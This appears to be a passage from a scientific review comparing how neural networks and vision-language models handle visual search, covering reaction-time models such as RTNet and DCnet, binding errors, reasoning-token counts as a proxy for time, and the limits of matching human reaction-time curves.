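Later steps are worthwhile only if they reduce errors enough to justify the extra processing. The network took longer when something covered part of the object, although nothing covered the objects in its training images. Its times also correlated with human reaction times on small photographs of ten kinds of object, even after Butkus and colleagues controlled for each image's difficulty. Both people and the network were fastest for cars and slowest for deer.

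A similar penalty for waiting may explain UNREAL's flat response times in Psychlab. If so, a network trained to respond quickly should show a search slope only when crowded displays need more processing.

Another approach is to train the network on human reaction times. In *RTify*, Cheng, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) adjusted a recurrent network so that the number of steps it takes matches human reaction times. They also trained a version to balance speed and accuracy without human data. This second version is the stronger test of whether human reaction times follow from the demands of the task, because the first was trained to match them.

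Matching average reaction times is also easier than matching their whole distribution. *Integrating vision and decision-making models with end-to-end trainable recurrent neural networks* (2024) reports that a simple function based on Goetschalckx and colleagues' metric failed to reproduce the distribution of human reaction times in its task. Adding an accumulator to the vision network improved the fit.

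### Why weak evidence gives slow and skewed times

Suppose that evidence for the correct answer grows at an average rate *v*, and that noise adds a variance of 1 per unit of time. The observer responds when the total reaches a threshold *a*. The response times then have

$$\text{mean} = \frac{a}{v} \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\sqrt{a}}{v^{3/2}} \qquad \text{skewness} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{av}}$$

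Skewness is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and positive for one with a long tail of slow responses. With a threshold of 10, the formulas and the percentiles of the same distribution are:

| | Strong evidence (*v* = 1) | Weak evidence (*v* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 10 | 20 |
| Fastest 10% of responses take less than | 6.4 | 10.5 |
| Slowest 10% of responses take more than | 14.2 | 31.8 |
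| Skewness | 0.95 | 1.34 |

Halving the rate delays the fast responses by about 4 units and the slow ones by about 18. The time depends on the threshold divided by the rate, so the same chance drop in the rate adds much more time when the evidence is weak. For example, if chance raises or lowers the rate by 0.3 during a trial, the observer with strong evidence takes 10/1.3 = 7.7 or 10/0.7 = 14.3 units, while the observer with weak evidence takes 10/0.8 = 12.5 or 10/0.2 = 50.

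### RTNet and its rivals

*The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) describes RTNet, which combines AlexNet with an accumulator. Training gives each of RTNet's weights a range of plausible values. The network draws a new set of weights every time it processes the image, so each pass gives slightly different probabilities. RTNet adds up the probabilities for each answer separately and responds when one total reaches a threshold *k*. Its reaction time is the number of passes.

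If each pass gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the threshold is 3, RTNet responds after four passes. If the probability is 0.45, it needs seven, unless another answer's total reaches the threshold first.

Rafiei and colleagues compared RTNet with three other networks, BLNet, CNet and MSDNet. CNet passes information between its blocks of layers with a delay, so an early answer relies on incomplete processing in the later blocks. MSDNet can answer at several depths and stops once its confidence is high enough. Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues had earlier proposed MSDNet as a model of human reaction times in *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (2020). When they added enough noise to bring people and the network to similar accuracy, the accuracy of both rose with time in much the same way.

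In the new experiment, 60 people identified handwritten digits from 1 to 8 in visual noise. Each digit appeared for 300 ms. The noise was either weak or strong, and the instructions stressed either speed or accuracy. Each person saw 480 images twice. The researchers trained 60 copies of each network and set the noise and thresholds so that the networks' accuracy matched human accuracy.

| | People | RTNet | CNet | BLNet | MSDNet |
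|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images that received two different answers | 36% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| People or copies (of 60) slower on harder images | 60 | 58 | 23 | 59 | 36 |
| Errors slower than correct answers? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, faster |
| Prediction of a person's times, as a share of the noise ceiling | | 79.6% | 20.3% | 64.4% | 50% |

The noise ceiling is how well the average of the other 59 people predicts one person's times. RTNet came closest to it and remained the best predictor of reaction times within each of the four conditions. The comparison of repeated answers was less fair, because only RTNet contained a source of randomness.

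RTNet also predicted the group's reaction times better than any individual person did. It had an advantage in this comparison because its prediction was an average over 60 copies, and averaging removes much of the noise that a single person's times contain.

In Rafiei and colleagues' study, both the participants and RTNet had more skewed reaction times for easy images, which does not fit the simple accumulator. Rafiei and colleagues list the opposite pattern, greater skew on harder tasks, among the established features of human reaction times. The human result may have arisen because the analysis excluded unusually slow and fast responses, which shortens the tail.

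### What RTNet would do with a search display

RTNet's stopping rule would be a problem in search because it limits how much reaction times can vary. The probabilities from each pass add up to 1, so after *n* passes with eight possible answers, the leading total is at least *n*/8. RTNet must therefore respond after between *k* and 8*k* passes. A present-or-absent search has only two answers, so the range narrows to between *k* and 2*k* passes and, apart from rounding, the slowest decision can take at most twice as long as the fastest.

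Human reaction times vary more than that. When people look for a 2 among 5s and there isn't one, each additional item adds 95 ms, so they take 1,425 ms longer with 18 items than with 3. With a fixed threshold, RTNet could match this increase only if it took at least 1,425 ms to decide about three items, which is implausibly slow. A rule in which evidence for one answer counts against the other would remove this limit, because conflicting evidence could then cancel out for any length of time.

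The network's features are a separate problem, because AlexNet had large set-size effects in Põder's tests even in searches for simple features. If a network like this gave an accumulator weaker evidence as items were added, the accumulator would respond more slowly, so its reaction times would probably rise with set size in searches where people's barely do.

### Fitting the network to one person's trials

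The visual accumulator model goes further in its use of human data. A seven-layer CNN looks at the image and sets the rate at which evidence grows for each response. The image, the chosen response and the reaction time from every trial then determine the CNN's weights and the accumulator's settings together. On one trial, the time to reach a response is

$$\text{RT} = t_0 + \frac{b - s}{r}$$

where *t*₀ is the time for everything except the decision, *b* is the threshold, *s* is the starting level and *r* is the rate. The starting level and the rate vary at random between trials, but there is no noise within a trial.

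Its developers fitted a separate model to each of 75 people who had completed at least 25,000 trials of an online game. The players reported which way a central bird was pointing while ignoring the surrounding birds, called flankers. People are slower and make more errors when the flankers point another way. On images left out of the fitting, the models' average reaction times correlated with the players' at 0.99, and the extra time caused by conflicting flankers correlated at 0.77.

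These figures show that the model can describe individuals, but not that learning the task produces human reaction times. When the same CNN learned only to give the correct direction, conflicting flankers did not reduce its accuracy. With conflicting flankers, people made more errors when they responded quickly, whereas the fitted models made more when they responded slowly. The developers suggest that the model lacks visual processing that changes during a trial.

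A flanker display resembles a search display in that other items interfere with the target. But the players always knew the target was the central bird, so the model never had to find it.

### A recurrent network that searches

In 2024, Govindarajan, Iyer and colleagues tested a recurrent CNN on search itself in *Flexible Context-Driven Sensory Processing in Dynamical Vision Models*. Their network, DCnet, has four layers modelled on areas of the visual cortex, with some units that excite their neighbours and others that inhibit them. It first receives a picture of what to look for, and its response to that picture changes how it processes the display. DCnet learned to count the objects in a scene that matched a colour, a shape or both. The researchers then replaced its output layer and trained it further to report whether a target was present.

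In the colour task, the target was a disc among one to seven discs of another colour. Govindarajan and colleagues used the entropy of the final output as a substitute for reaction time. The entropy hardly changed with the number of distractors when the colours were very different (*r* = −0.11), but rose when they were similar (*r* = 0.55). They then retrained the network to use the uncertainty measure from Goetschalckx and colleagues, averaged over time, and the correlations were 0.2 for very different colours and 0.92 for similar ones.

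People show the same pattern, with flat searches for distinct targets and slopes for similar ones. It also fits Duncan and Humphreys's account, in which similarity determines how much each distractor slows the search. But a correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, not how steep the line is, so even a tiny increase can have a correlation of 0.92. Comparing the network with published findings also does not test whether its slopes are the right size.

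In another task, the target was a T among Ls or an L among Ts, and the distractors' orientations varied by different amounts. The entropy was higher when the orientations varied more, and people also search more slowly among mixed distractors. The number of distractors was constant, so this experiment did not test the effect of set size.

People take longer to report that a target is absent than that it is present, but DCnet did not reproduce this difference. Govindarajan and colleagues suggest that entropy may be an imperfect measure. A probability of 0.9 gives an entropy of 0.47 bits whether it is for "present" or for "absent".

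The final entropy also doesn't measure how long DCnet took, since the network ran for the same number of steps on every trial. It could also be computed for a feedforward CNN. The retrained version tests recurrence better because its measure tracks uncertainty throughout the trial, but it was less accurate, at 86% compared with 95%.

### Whole distributions in a very large search

Recent work has started to use the shape of reaction time distributions. Van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional signatures of computation*, asked 94 people to find a 7-by-7-pixel face in displays of between 400 and nearly 320,000 pixels, where the other pixels were randomly black or white. The researchers subtracted the time people needed when the face was bright pink, which removed most of the time spent moving the mouse.

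They compared people with three models. Two are accumulators that sample one location at a time, either at random or wherever the target currently seems most likely, and neither takes pixels as input. The third is a simple spiking network, whose units either fire or stay silent. It processes a patch of 90 by 90 pixels and simultaneously compares many places in it with the pattern of the face, with more comparisons near the centre. If a unit fires, the network checks the same patch again. Otherwise it moves to a random patch and keeps no record of where it has been.

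Average reaction times rose roughly in a straight line with display size for people and for all three models, so the averages could not show which model matched people best. On two measures of fit, the spiking network's distribution of reaction times was closest to people's, followed by the guided accumulator's and then the random accumulator's.

Looking at random places produces a long tail of slow searches. In a display of 160,000 pixels, one patch covers about a twentieth of the area, so a network that always recognised the face inside a patch would need about 20 looks on average, ignoring edge effects. Half of the searches would end within 14 looks, but 5% would take more than 57. If the network never returned to the same place, every search would end within about 20 looks.

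The result is good evidence that distributions contain information that slopes miss, but weaker evidence for this particular model. To compare the shapes, van Valkenhoef and colleagues divided each time by the number of pixels and stretched each model's time scale to fit each person, so the fit does not test the size of the slope. The models also differ in several ways at once, including memory and how much of the image they process at each look, so the ranking does not show which difference matters. The researchers also caution that different mechanisms can produce similar distributions.

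Every display contained a target, and the spiking network stopped only after comparing its answer with the true location. Like eccNET, it cannot answer "absent" or produce false alarms.

A different kind of recurrent model learns where to look next. *Human-like Behavior and Neural Representations Emerge in a Goal-driven Model* (2024) describes a network that sees sharply only near the centre of gaze and combines a CNN with a recurrent part that chooses each fixation. It learned to search natural scenes without eye-tracking data, and its behaviour was highly consistent with people's. Learning where to look could improve on eccNET's fixed rule for choosing fixations, but the model produces a sequence of eye movements, not a time for each decision.

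### Four results at once

Most of these models have not yet faced the manipulations that define search experiments:

| Model | Tested on | Set size varied? | Target–distractor similarity varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLNet | Animate or inanimate objects, noisy digits | No | No |
| Network of Goetschalckx and colleagues | Grouping, falling balls, mazes, scenes | No | No |
| Network of Butkus and colleagues | Naming objects | No | No |
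| RTNet | Noisy digits | No | No |
| Visual accumulator model | Flankers | No | No |
| DCnet | Colour search, T and L search | Yes, for colour | Yes, for colour |
| Spiking network | Search among pixels | Display size instead | No |

A complete model would have to reproduce search slopes, target-absent reaction times, error rates and reaction time distributions on the same displays with the same model settings. Each result is easier to match alone, because a change that improves the match to one can worsen the match to another.

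Take an accumulator that answers "present" when the evidence reaches *a* and "absent" when it reaches −*a*. The evidence moves at a rate *v* towards the correct answer, with the same noise as before:

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2av}} \qquad\qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

If *av* is 1.95, the observer makes errors on 2% of trials. If extra items halve the rate *v*, the average time increases by 56%, which produces a search slope, but errors rise to 12.5%. Both changes are the same whether or not a target is present.

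In people, reaction times and errors both depend on whether a target is present. Reaction times rise more steeply with set size when there is no target, and misses increase with set size while false alarms hardly change. A model therefore needs a way to treat "present" and "absent" responses differently, such as the separate signal for giving up in Guided Search. That signal must also end searches at times that match people's target-absent reaction times, whose distribution widens as items are added.

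## The same tests on vision-language models

Researchers can give a vision-language model the same display and question they give a person, such as whether the picture contains a red T, and it can answer in words. Most of these models process the image with a transformer that, like SigLIP, divides it into patches. In every layer, each patch can draw on information from all the others, whereas a CNN's early filters are local. The transformer's output goes to a language model, which writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes another pass through the language model, so a model that writes out its reasoning can do more computation for a hard display than for an easy one. When a model answers immediately, researchers can measure only its errors.

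### The binding problem

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on search displays with 4 to 50 distractors. All four models were always right when the target was a green circle among red circles. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy dropped substantially as objects were added.

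Campbell and colleagues attribute these errors to the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong to which object. If a network registers only which colors and shapes a display contains, it cannot detect a green L among red Ls and green Ts, because the display contains the same colors and shapes without it. People make similar errors when they cannot attend to the items one at a time, and sometimes report a combination of features that was not there.

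To test this explanation, the researchers asked the models to list the objects in scenes of 10 to 15 coloured shapes, and varied the number of "feature triplets". A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because mixing up their features can produce a yellow X. The models made the most errors in the scenes with the most triplets, so the number of objects was not the only cause.

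The search results alone are weaker evidence. The feature search used circles and the conjunction search used letters, so only the conjunction search required the models to tell similar shapes apart. The models also had to describe every shape before answering, and they may have made some errors while writing long lists.

Later work looked for the problem inside models whose weights are public. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced binding errors to failures in a mechanism that tracks objects by their position. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, showed single coloured letters to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and compared its internal responses to them. The similarities between responses correlated at 0.93 with those expected if the model codes colour and shape separately, and at 0.63 with those expected if each combination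 has its own code. In search displays, the model gave most weight to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained the model to write down the coordinates, shape and colour of each object in turn, stopping when it reached the target. Another version learned to answer directly, and both were nearly perfect on displays of 50 objects with one target. When the displays contained several targets, which should have made the task easier, only the version that wrote down coordinates still did well.

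The pointing model's token count should also rise about twice as steeply with the number of items when the target is absent as when it is present, as the one-at-a-time model predicts. But the training examples demonstrate this item-by-item procedure, so such slopes would not show that a network develops serial search by itself.

### Size, colour and light

In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) used the same digits in the feature and conjunction searches to make them more comparable. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B, along with 90 people who saw each display for a limited time. The task was to say which quarter of the image contained the target, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

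The target was a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s. When it had a unique colour, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, and its accuracy did not decline as the number of distractors rose to 99. Its accuracy did decline with more distractors when all the digits had the same colour, and when only a combination of colour and shape identified the target. With a uniquely coloured target, Claude was right 68% of the time and Llama only 55%, and Claude's accuracy declined slightly as distractors were added.

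In some of its errors, GPT-4o may have found the target but reported the wrong location. Even in the easy colour search, it was right for 98% of targets in the top right quarter but only 78% of those in the top left. In the search for a colour and shape combination, it chose the top right 48% of the time, although the targets were spread about equally over the four quarters. Accuracy that stays flat at 85% could therefore reflect near-perfect detection with a fixed rate of location errors.

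Results were more gradual in the size test, where the target was a circle slightly larger than the others. GPT-4o found the largest targets 83% of the time regardless of the number of distractors, while its accuracy for the smallest targets averaged 43% and fell as distractors were added. People showed much the same pattern. As in human search for tilted bars, the effect of adding distractors depended on how much the target differed from them.

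The third experiment resembled eccNET's lighting test. GPT-4o located 73% of discs that appeared to be lit from below among discs lit from above, and 55% in the reverse case. Its overall average was 52%, which implies about 40% for discs lit from the side. People also did better with vertical than with horizontal lighting, and best with discs lit from below. The number of discs made little difference to the models' accuracy in any of these searches, so the result reflects how well they distinguish the shading rather than how they search.

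Burden and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 100 or 1,000 displays of single-coloured 2s and 5s. Its accuracy rose substantially, even on displays with more distractors than the training displays had. It also improved at finding a T among Ls, but not at finding a target defined by a combination of colour and shape.

### People and models on identical displays

Campbell and colleagues tested no people on their search displays, and Burden and colleagues tested a fairly small group. In *Human-Like Attention?* (2026), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues gave the same images to 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning turned off, and Gemma 3 27B. This team is separate from the one that developed IVSN.

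The target was always a plain yellow square, or a plain yellow cube in the three-dimensional scenes. There were nine kinds of search, with 4 to 256 items per image and a target in half the images. Each person did 126 trials with no time limit, but the analysis left out responses slower than 20 seconds. Each model answered ten times for each of the 6,300 images, with a different number of dots added to the question each time to vary the responses.

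People's reaction times barely changed with set size when the target had a unique colour, and the models made errors on fewer than 5% of these images at every set size. The other searches became harder for people as items were added. Across the nine searches in two and three dimensions, the models' error rates had a rank correlation of 0.91 with people's reaction times and 0.82 with people's error rates.

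These correlations compare the order of 18 averages, each taken over all set sizes. They show that the models made more errors in the kinds of search that took people longer, but they do not compare search slopes. The averages also combine images with and without a target, which hides a large difference between people and the models:

| Distractors around the yellow target | Models' errors with the most items |
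|---|---|
| Textured yellow squares | Missed about half the targets, with almost no false alarms |
| Yellow circles and blue squares | Missed at most 9% of targets, but reported a target in over half the images without one |
| Yellow spheres, blue cubes and textured yellow cubes | Missed up to 79% of targets, with almost no false alarms |

In all but the easiest searches, people were slower but more accurate when there was no target. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models answer "present" or "absent" by default when a display is too complex, because they cannot take longer to check it.

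D-prime measures the ability to detect the target separately from this bias. It is 1.3 for 91% hits and 50% false alarms, roughly the second row of the table, and 1.5 for the last row, with 21% hits and an assumed 1% false alarms. The two searches are then about equally hard for the models, although their errors are mostly false alarms in the first and misses in the second. In the last row, the best criterion would raise accuracy from 60% to about 78%, so much of the apparent failure there may come from the models' decision rule rather than their representation of the objects.

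People found the yellow square more easily among three kinds of distractor (yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles) than among two (yellow circles and blue squares), but the models made more errors with three. Zhang and colleagues think people ignored everything blue. In a display of 128 items, this leaves 65 yellow items to check when there are two kinds of distractor, but only 43 when there are three. The models answered in one step, so they had no chance to pick out the yellow items first and then check their shapes. Testing a reasoning model on these two searches would show whether extra steps produce the human pattern.

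### Reasoning tokens in place of milliseconds

Wick tested six model configurations, several of which could reason before answering. The target was a red T, either among black Ts (feature search) or among red Ls and black Ts (conjunction search). The displays held 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters. Each combination of search type, set size and target presence had 25 trials.

Every model was perfect at feature search. In conjunction search with 32 letters, GPT-4o was right on 50% of trials and o4-mini, an earlier reasoning model, was right on 54%. Almost none of the errors were false alarms, so GPT-4o must have answered "no" to nearly every display. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 90% of trials when it answered immediately and 98% when it reasoned first. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also reached 98%. The sharp fall in accuracy that earlier studies found was therefore specific to particular models. Newer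 models have since replaced all of those tested, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

Wick counted the tokens used by the models that reasoned. GPT-5.5 used about 5 more tokens for each added letter in conjunction searches with a target, and almost no more in feature search. Across 16 average values, its token counts correlated at 0.73 with the reaction times of Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz's observers. Half of these averages came from feature search, where both token counts and reaction times barely rose with set size, so some of the correlation reflects only the difference between the two tasks. The displays also differed, and Wick had to pair the four human set sizes with the models' larger ones.

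Nobody can convert a token into milliseconds, but the ratio between two slopes has no units. Here are the human slopes in milliseconds per item and GPT-5.5's in tokens per item:

| Search | Observer | Target present | Target absent | Absent ÷ present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | People | 9.2 | 25.7 | 2.8 |
| Conjunction | GPT-5.5 | 4.98 | 2.94 | 0.6 |
| 2 among 5s | People | 43 | 95 | 2.2 |
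| T among Ls | GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 12.5 | 3.3 |

In conjunction search, GPT-5.5's slope was steeper when a target was present than when it was absent, the reverse of the human result. Wick suggests the model may find a likely target and then use extra tokens to confirm it, but stop early when it is going to answer "no".

Wick presents this reversal as a general difference between people and models, but GPT-5.5 had the human ordering when it looked for a black T among black Ls. When there was no target, its average rose from about 80 tokens with four letters to 422 with 32. The reversal may therefore depend on colour. Perhaps the model can dismiss a display quickly when only the red letters matter, but has to check more letters when they are all black. The text of its reasoning could help to test this.

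Claude Opus 4.8, which adjusts its own amount of reasoning, generated hardly any. When searching for a T among Ls, it used three or four tokens per trial at every set size and made no errors. It evidently could answer from the processed image without written reasoning. GPT-5.5's slope may therefore reflect how that model responds to a crowded display rather than how much computation the task needs.

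In conjunction search, when a target was present, o4-mini's token count did not rise reliably with set size, but its accuracy fell almost to chance. A flat token count, like a CNN's fixed processing time, is not evidence of pop-out unless the answers are correct.

### The tilted bar again

Wick also tested the asymmetry between vertical bars and bars tilted 45 degrees. The hardest case for both models was deciding whether a display of only vertical bars contained a tilted one. GPT-5.5 answered correctly every time but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when it had to rule out a vertical bar among tilted ones. Opus 4.8 was right on only 51 of 100 trials, compared with 96 in the reverse case.

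People easily find a tilted bar among vertical ones, so they should also find it easy to confirm that no tilted bar is present. The models' asymmetry is therefore the reverse of the human one, as eccNET's was with uniform distractors. The two results are not directly comparable, because eccNET never searched a display without a target. The questions also differed in one word, "tilted" or "vertical", and Wick notes that this word could have affected the answers.

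None of these studies varied the angle between target and distractors. In the closest experiment, from *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025), people and models judged whether a rotated shape matched another or was its mirror image. As the angle between the shapes grew, people took longer and the models made more errors, especially beyond 75 degrees. For angles up to 90 degrees, human reaction time and model accuracy correlated at −0.88. However, a larger angle between target and distractors makes search easier, so this result cannot show how the models would respond to more distinct targets.

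### Whether tokens can stand for time

A crowded display has more letters to tell apart, so it might take more tokens because small shapes are hard to see. To test this, Wick blurred images of 16 and 32 letters by shrinking and re-enlarging them, which kept the letters' colours and positions. If poor visibility explained the token counts, sharp images should have needed the fewest tokens. With 32 letters, GPT-5.5 used at least as many tokens for sharp images as for mildly blurred ones, and its count rose only with extreme blur.

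The control makes poor visibility an unlikely explanation for most of the slope in GPT-5.5, but Opus 4.8 used too few tokens to be informative. Blurring cannot rule out that a model simply writes more about a busier picture, a possibility Wick acknowledges. Both models found the target at every level of blur, so even the blurriest images contained enough detail to distinguish a T from an L.

Studies of reasoning in text face a similar problem. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people took longer on longer questions (*r* = 0.67), so the study removed the effect of length before comparing reaction times with token counts. Search studies can't simply remove the effect of the number of items, because that effect is what the slope measures. One option is to keep the number of items fixed and vary only how many could be the target, as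 Eckstein did with boxes around the ellipses.

Token counts do correlate with human response times in several other tasks. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, describe a 2025 study by de Varda and colleagues in which the length of a model's reasoning predicted how long people took on individual problems, with an average correlation of 0.57 across seven kinds of task. Critics replied that models also write long passages about trivial sums such as 2 + 2, and that the text may not reflect the computation that produces the answer.

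Hu and Wang tested two open models on arithmetic, logic and other reasoning tasks. The models produced more tokens for harder sums, such as those with three numbers instead of two, in 47 of 48 comparisons. This suggests that token counts reflect difficulty and not just general verbosity. Setting the models to low, medium or high effort hardly changed the correlation between token counts and human times. But it also hardly changed the token counts in most tasks, so this is weak evidence that the correlation would hold if effort really changed.

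The way a model learns to reason matters more. Hu and Wang report that the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34 in smaller models trained to copy the reasoning of larger ones. A token slope therefore depends on training as well as on the task, so two models with equally good vision could have different slopes.

A slope in tokens per item also assumes that the tokens needed for each item add together. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test in which ten reasoning models worked on pairs of problems. The effort for a pair should have equalled the sum of the efforts for its parts, but it did not for any model. Search items are much simpler than those problems, but the result is a reason to plot tokens at every set size before fitting a straight line.

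Written reasoning also cannot always replace shifts of attention. When Budny and colleagues asked models to count shapes, training in reasoning raised accuracy to 99.7% if the shapes were separate and differently coloured, so that words could identify each one. The training did not significantly improve accuracy when the shapes overlapped. People can attend to a place without naming what is there, so the number of tokens a model writes is a better substitute for human search time when a few words can identify each item.

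### What carries over to CNNs

A CNN writes no text, so reasoning tokens cannot stand in for the reaction time it lacks. They also reveal little about the image-processing network in a vision-language model, which is the part most like a CNN. That network does the same amount of computation for every image of a given size, and the slope arises later, in the language model. Attaching the same language model to a CNN might produce a similar slope.

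Zhang and colleagues' results show why tests of CNNs should report misses and false alarms separately. Nicholson and Prinz's networks were more accurate when the target was absent, whereas Zhang and colleagues' models did much better when it was present in the simple conjunction search. A shift in criterion could contribute to either result. If the criterion also shifts between tasks, it can change how the tasks rank in percent correct even if d-prime stays the same.

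The binding explanation could apply to CNNs too, since units in the late layers of VGG-16 respond to several items at once. But it predicts trouble only with conjunctions, and in Põder's tests AlexNet's d-prime fell just as steeply for simple features. The vision-language models did much better with unique colours. Their larger training sets, different image networks and different ways of reading out the features could all contribute to this difference. Comparing accuracy with d-prime may also exaggerate it.

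CNNs remain more useful than vision-language models for finding causes. Gupta and colleagues reversed eccNET's lighting asymmetry by rotating every photograph in its training set. Researchers outside OpenAI cannot retrain GPT-4o this way, and its training text may include descriptions of the human experiments. For comparisons of behaviour, however, Zhang and colleagues have produced a large set of human reaction times and errors for displays that a network can also process, which most CNN studies lack. Testing a CNN on their nine searches would show whether the same ones are hard for it and whether, like people, it does better when more of the distractors are blue.

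## What a matching reaction-time curve can establish

Even if a CNN found the same nine searches hard as people do, and its substitute for reaction time rose with set size just as people's times do, it might still search in a completely different way. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two clocks. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one but works by a different mechanism.

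### Serial and parallel searches with identical times

Long before psychologists tested networks, they faced the problem that different search processes can produce the same reaction-time curve. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains that a linear increase in reaction time with set size shows only that capacity is limited. Checking items one at a time produces this increase, but processing them all at once can too.

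If an observer checks eight items one after another, and the time for each item follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 25 ms, checking the whole display takes 200 ms on average.

Another observer works on all eight items at once. This observer has the same total capacity and divides it equally among the unfinished items. At the start, each item gets an eighth of the capacity and would take 200 ms on average at that rate. With eight items in progress, the first one finishes after an average of 200/8 = 25 ms. Each of the other seven would now take 175 ms, so the next one finishes after another 175/7 = 25 ms. With *k* items left, the average wait is always

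$$\frac{25k}{k} = 25 \text{ ms}$$

The expected remaining time in an exponential distribution does not depend on how much time has already passed, so the parallel observer's waits between completions have exactly the same distribution as the serial observer's checking times. The two observers' total times therefore also have the same distribution, with a mean of 200 ms and a standard deviation of 25√8, or about 71 ms.

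Displays with a target do not distinguish the two observers, because for both, the target is equally likely to be the first item to finish, the last, or any in between. The average search ends after 4.5 completions, or 112.5 ms. The parallel observer's slope is therefore also twice as steep without a target as with one, a ratio that psychologists have often taken as a sign of serial search.

A parallel observer with unlimited capacity is easier to recognise. Each item takes 25 ms on average however many there are, and the observer waits for the slowest:

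| Items | One at a time | All at once, fixed total capacity | All at once, unlimited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 25 ms | 25 ms |
| 2 | 50 ms | 50 ms | 38 ms |
| 4 | 100 ms | 100 ms | 52 ms |
| 8 | 200 ms | 200 ms | 68 ms |

The times in the last column still rise, but each added item costs less than the one before.

Townsend recommends other experiments to distinguish serial from parallel search. In one, every item in some displays is a target, so the observer can respond after processing any one item. With eight targets, the serial observer needs 25 ms, while the parallel observer with unlimited capacity needs about 3 ms. People tend to get faster with more targets, which Townsend counts as support for parallel processing. But the parallel observer with fixed capacity also needs 25 ms, so this test does not distinguish it from the serial observer, and Townsend advises combining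 several tests.

Thornton and Gilden (2007) reconsidered many search tasks using simulations and displays with several targets. They found that a parallel process with limited capacity explained many supposedly serial searches better than a serial one did, although some searches appeared to be serial.

Townsend considers a flat line better evidence for parallel search than a rising line is for serial search, but even a flat line is not conclusive. *35+ years of the additional singleton task*, a review of experiments on distraction by conspicuous items, points out that people might search small groups of items quickly, one after another, while processing the items within each group in parallel.

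Researchers already know whether a network is serial or parallel, because they built it. If the slope of its reaction-time curve matches the human slope, that therefore shows its mechanism can produce such a slope, but not that people use the same mechanism.

### Displays that are hard for everyone

Some displays may also be hard for both a network and a person because they contain less useful information. In a noisy image, two bars whose tilt differs by 5 degrees are harder to tell apart than two that differ by 45, whatever method the observer uses. Even an ideal observer makes more errors as items are added to a noisy display.

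This can produce a high correlation between people and a network that have nothing else in common. Suppose the difficulty of each display, measured by the ideal observer's error rate, correlates at 0.9 with people's reaction times and at 0.9 with the network's errors. If nothing else links the two, they will correlate with each other at

$$0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

The correlation of 0.91 between vision-language models' errors and human reaction times would require a value of about 0.95 for each.

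A stricter test asks whether two observers make errors on the same individual images more often than their accuracy predicts. If their accuracies are *p* and *q* and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share *e* of the images. Error consistency, *κ*, compares this with the observed share *o*:

$$e = pq + (1-p)(1-q) \qquad\qquad \kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}$$

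It is 0 when the observers agree no more than expected and 1 when they agree on every image.

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes a comparison of 52 networks with 90 people on object recognition. Networks trained on very large image collections nearly matched human accuracy on distorted pictures. But even the best networks' error consistency with people was only about half that between two people.

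Error consistency does not fully remove the effect of difficulty. Suppose half the images are so easy that two observers always get them right, and each observer is right on 60% of the others, where their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 80% of images overall, so they would be expected to agree on 68% by chance. They actually agree on 76%, which gives a *κ* of 0.25, although they share nothing beyond finding the same half easy. A search study that mixes displays of 3 and 18 items would have the same problem, so researchers should calculate error consistency separately for each set size and type of search.

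In the six-object task, IVSN came close to people's fixation counts only on average, so it would have done poorly on a test of individual displays.

Search asymmetries are harder to explain by difficulty alone. If both items are drawn equally clearly and the noise affects them equally, swapping the target and distractors doesn't change the amount of useful information, so any asymmetry must come from the observer. But two observers can acquire the same bias from similar experience without sharing a mechanism. Bowers and colleagues raise this possibility for mirror images, where people and networks both treat left-right reflections as more alike than upside-down reflections. Both encounter left-right reflections more often, so almost any system that learns from images might show the effect.

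### Choices that improve the fit

Researchers have to make several choices before they can compare a network with people, and each gives them a chance to improve the match. One choice is how to convert the network's measure to milliseconds. The conversion formula usually has two constants, which are enough to set both the slope and the intercept of a straight line. If researchers choose both constants to fit one human line, any network measure that rises in a straight line will match it perfectly. For example, a measure that rises by 0.002 per item can match a human slope of 43 ms per item if one unit counts as 21,500 ms, and a measure that rises by 0.2 per item can match it if one unit counts as 215 ms.

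The solution is to use the same constants for more data. The three tasks of Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz, with and without a target, give six lines, each with a slope and an intercept, or 12 numbers in total. Fitting two constants shared by all six lines leaves ten numbers that the network could get wrong. Gupta and colleagues went further with eccNET by taking both constants from a separate experiment.

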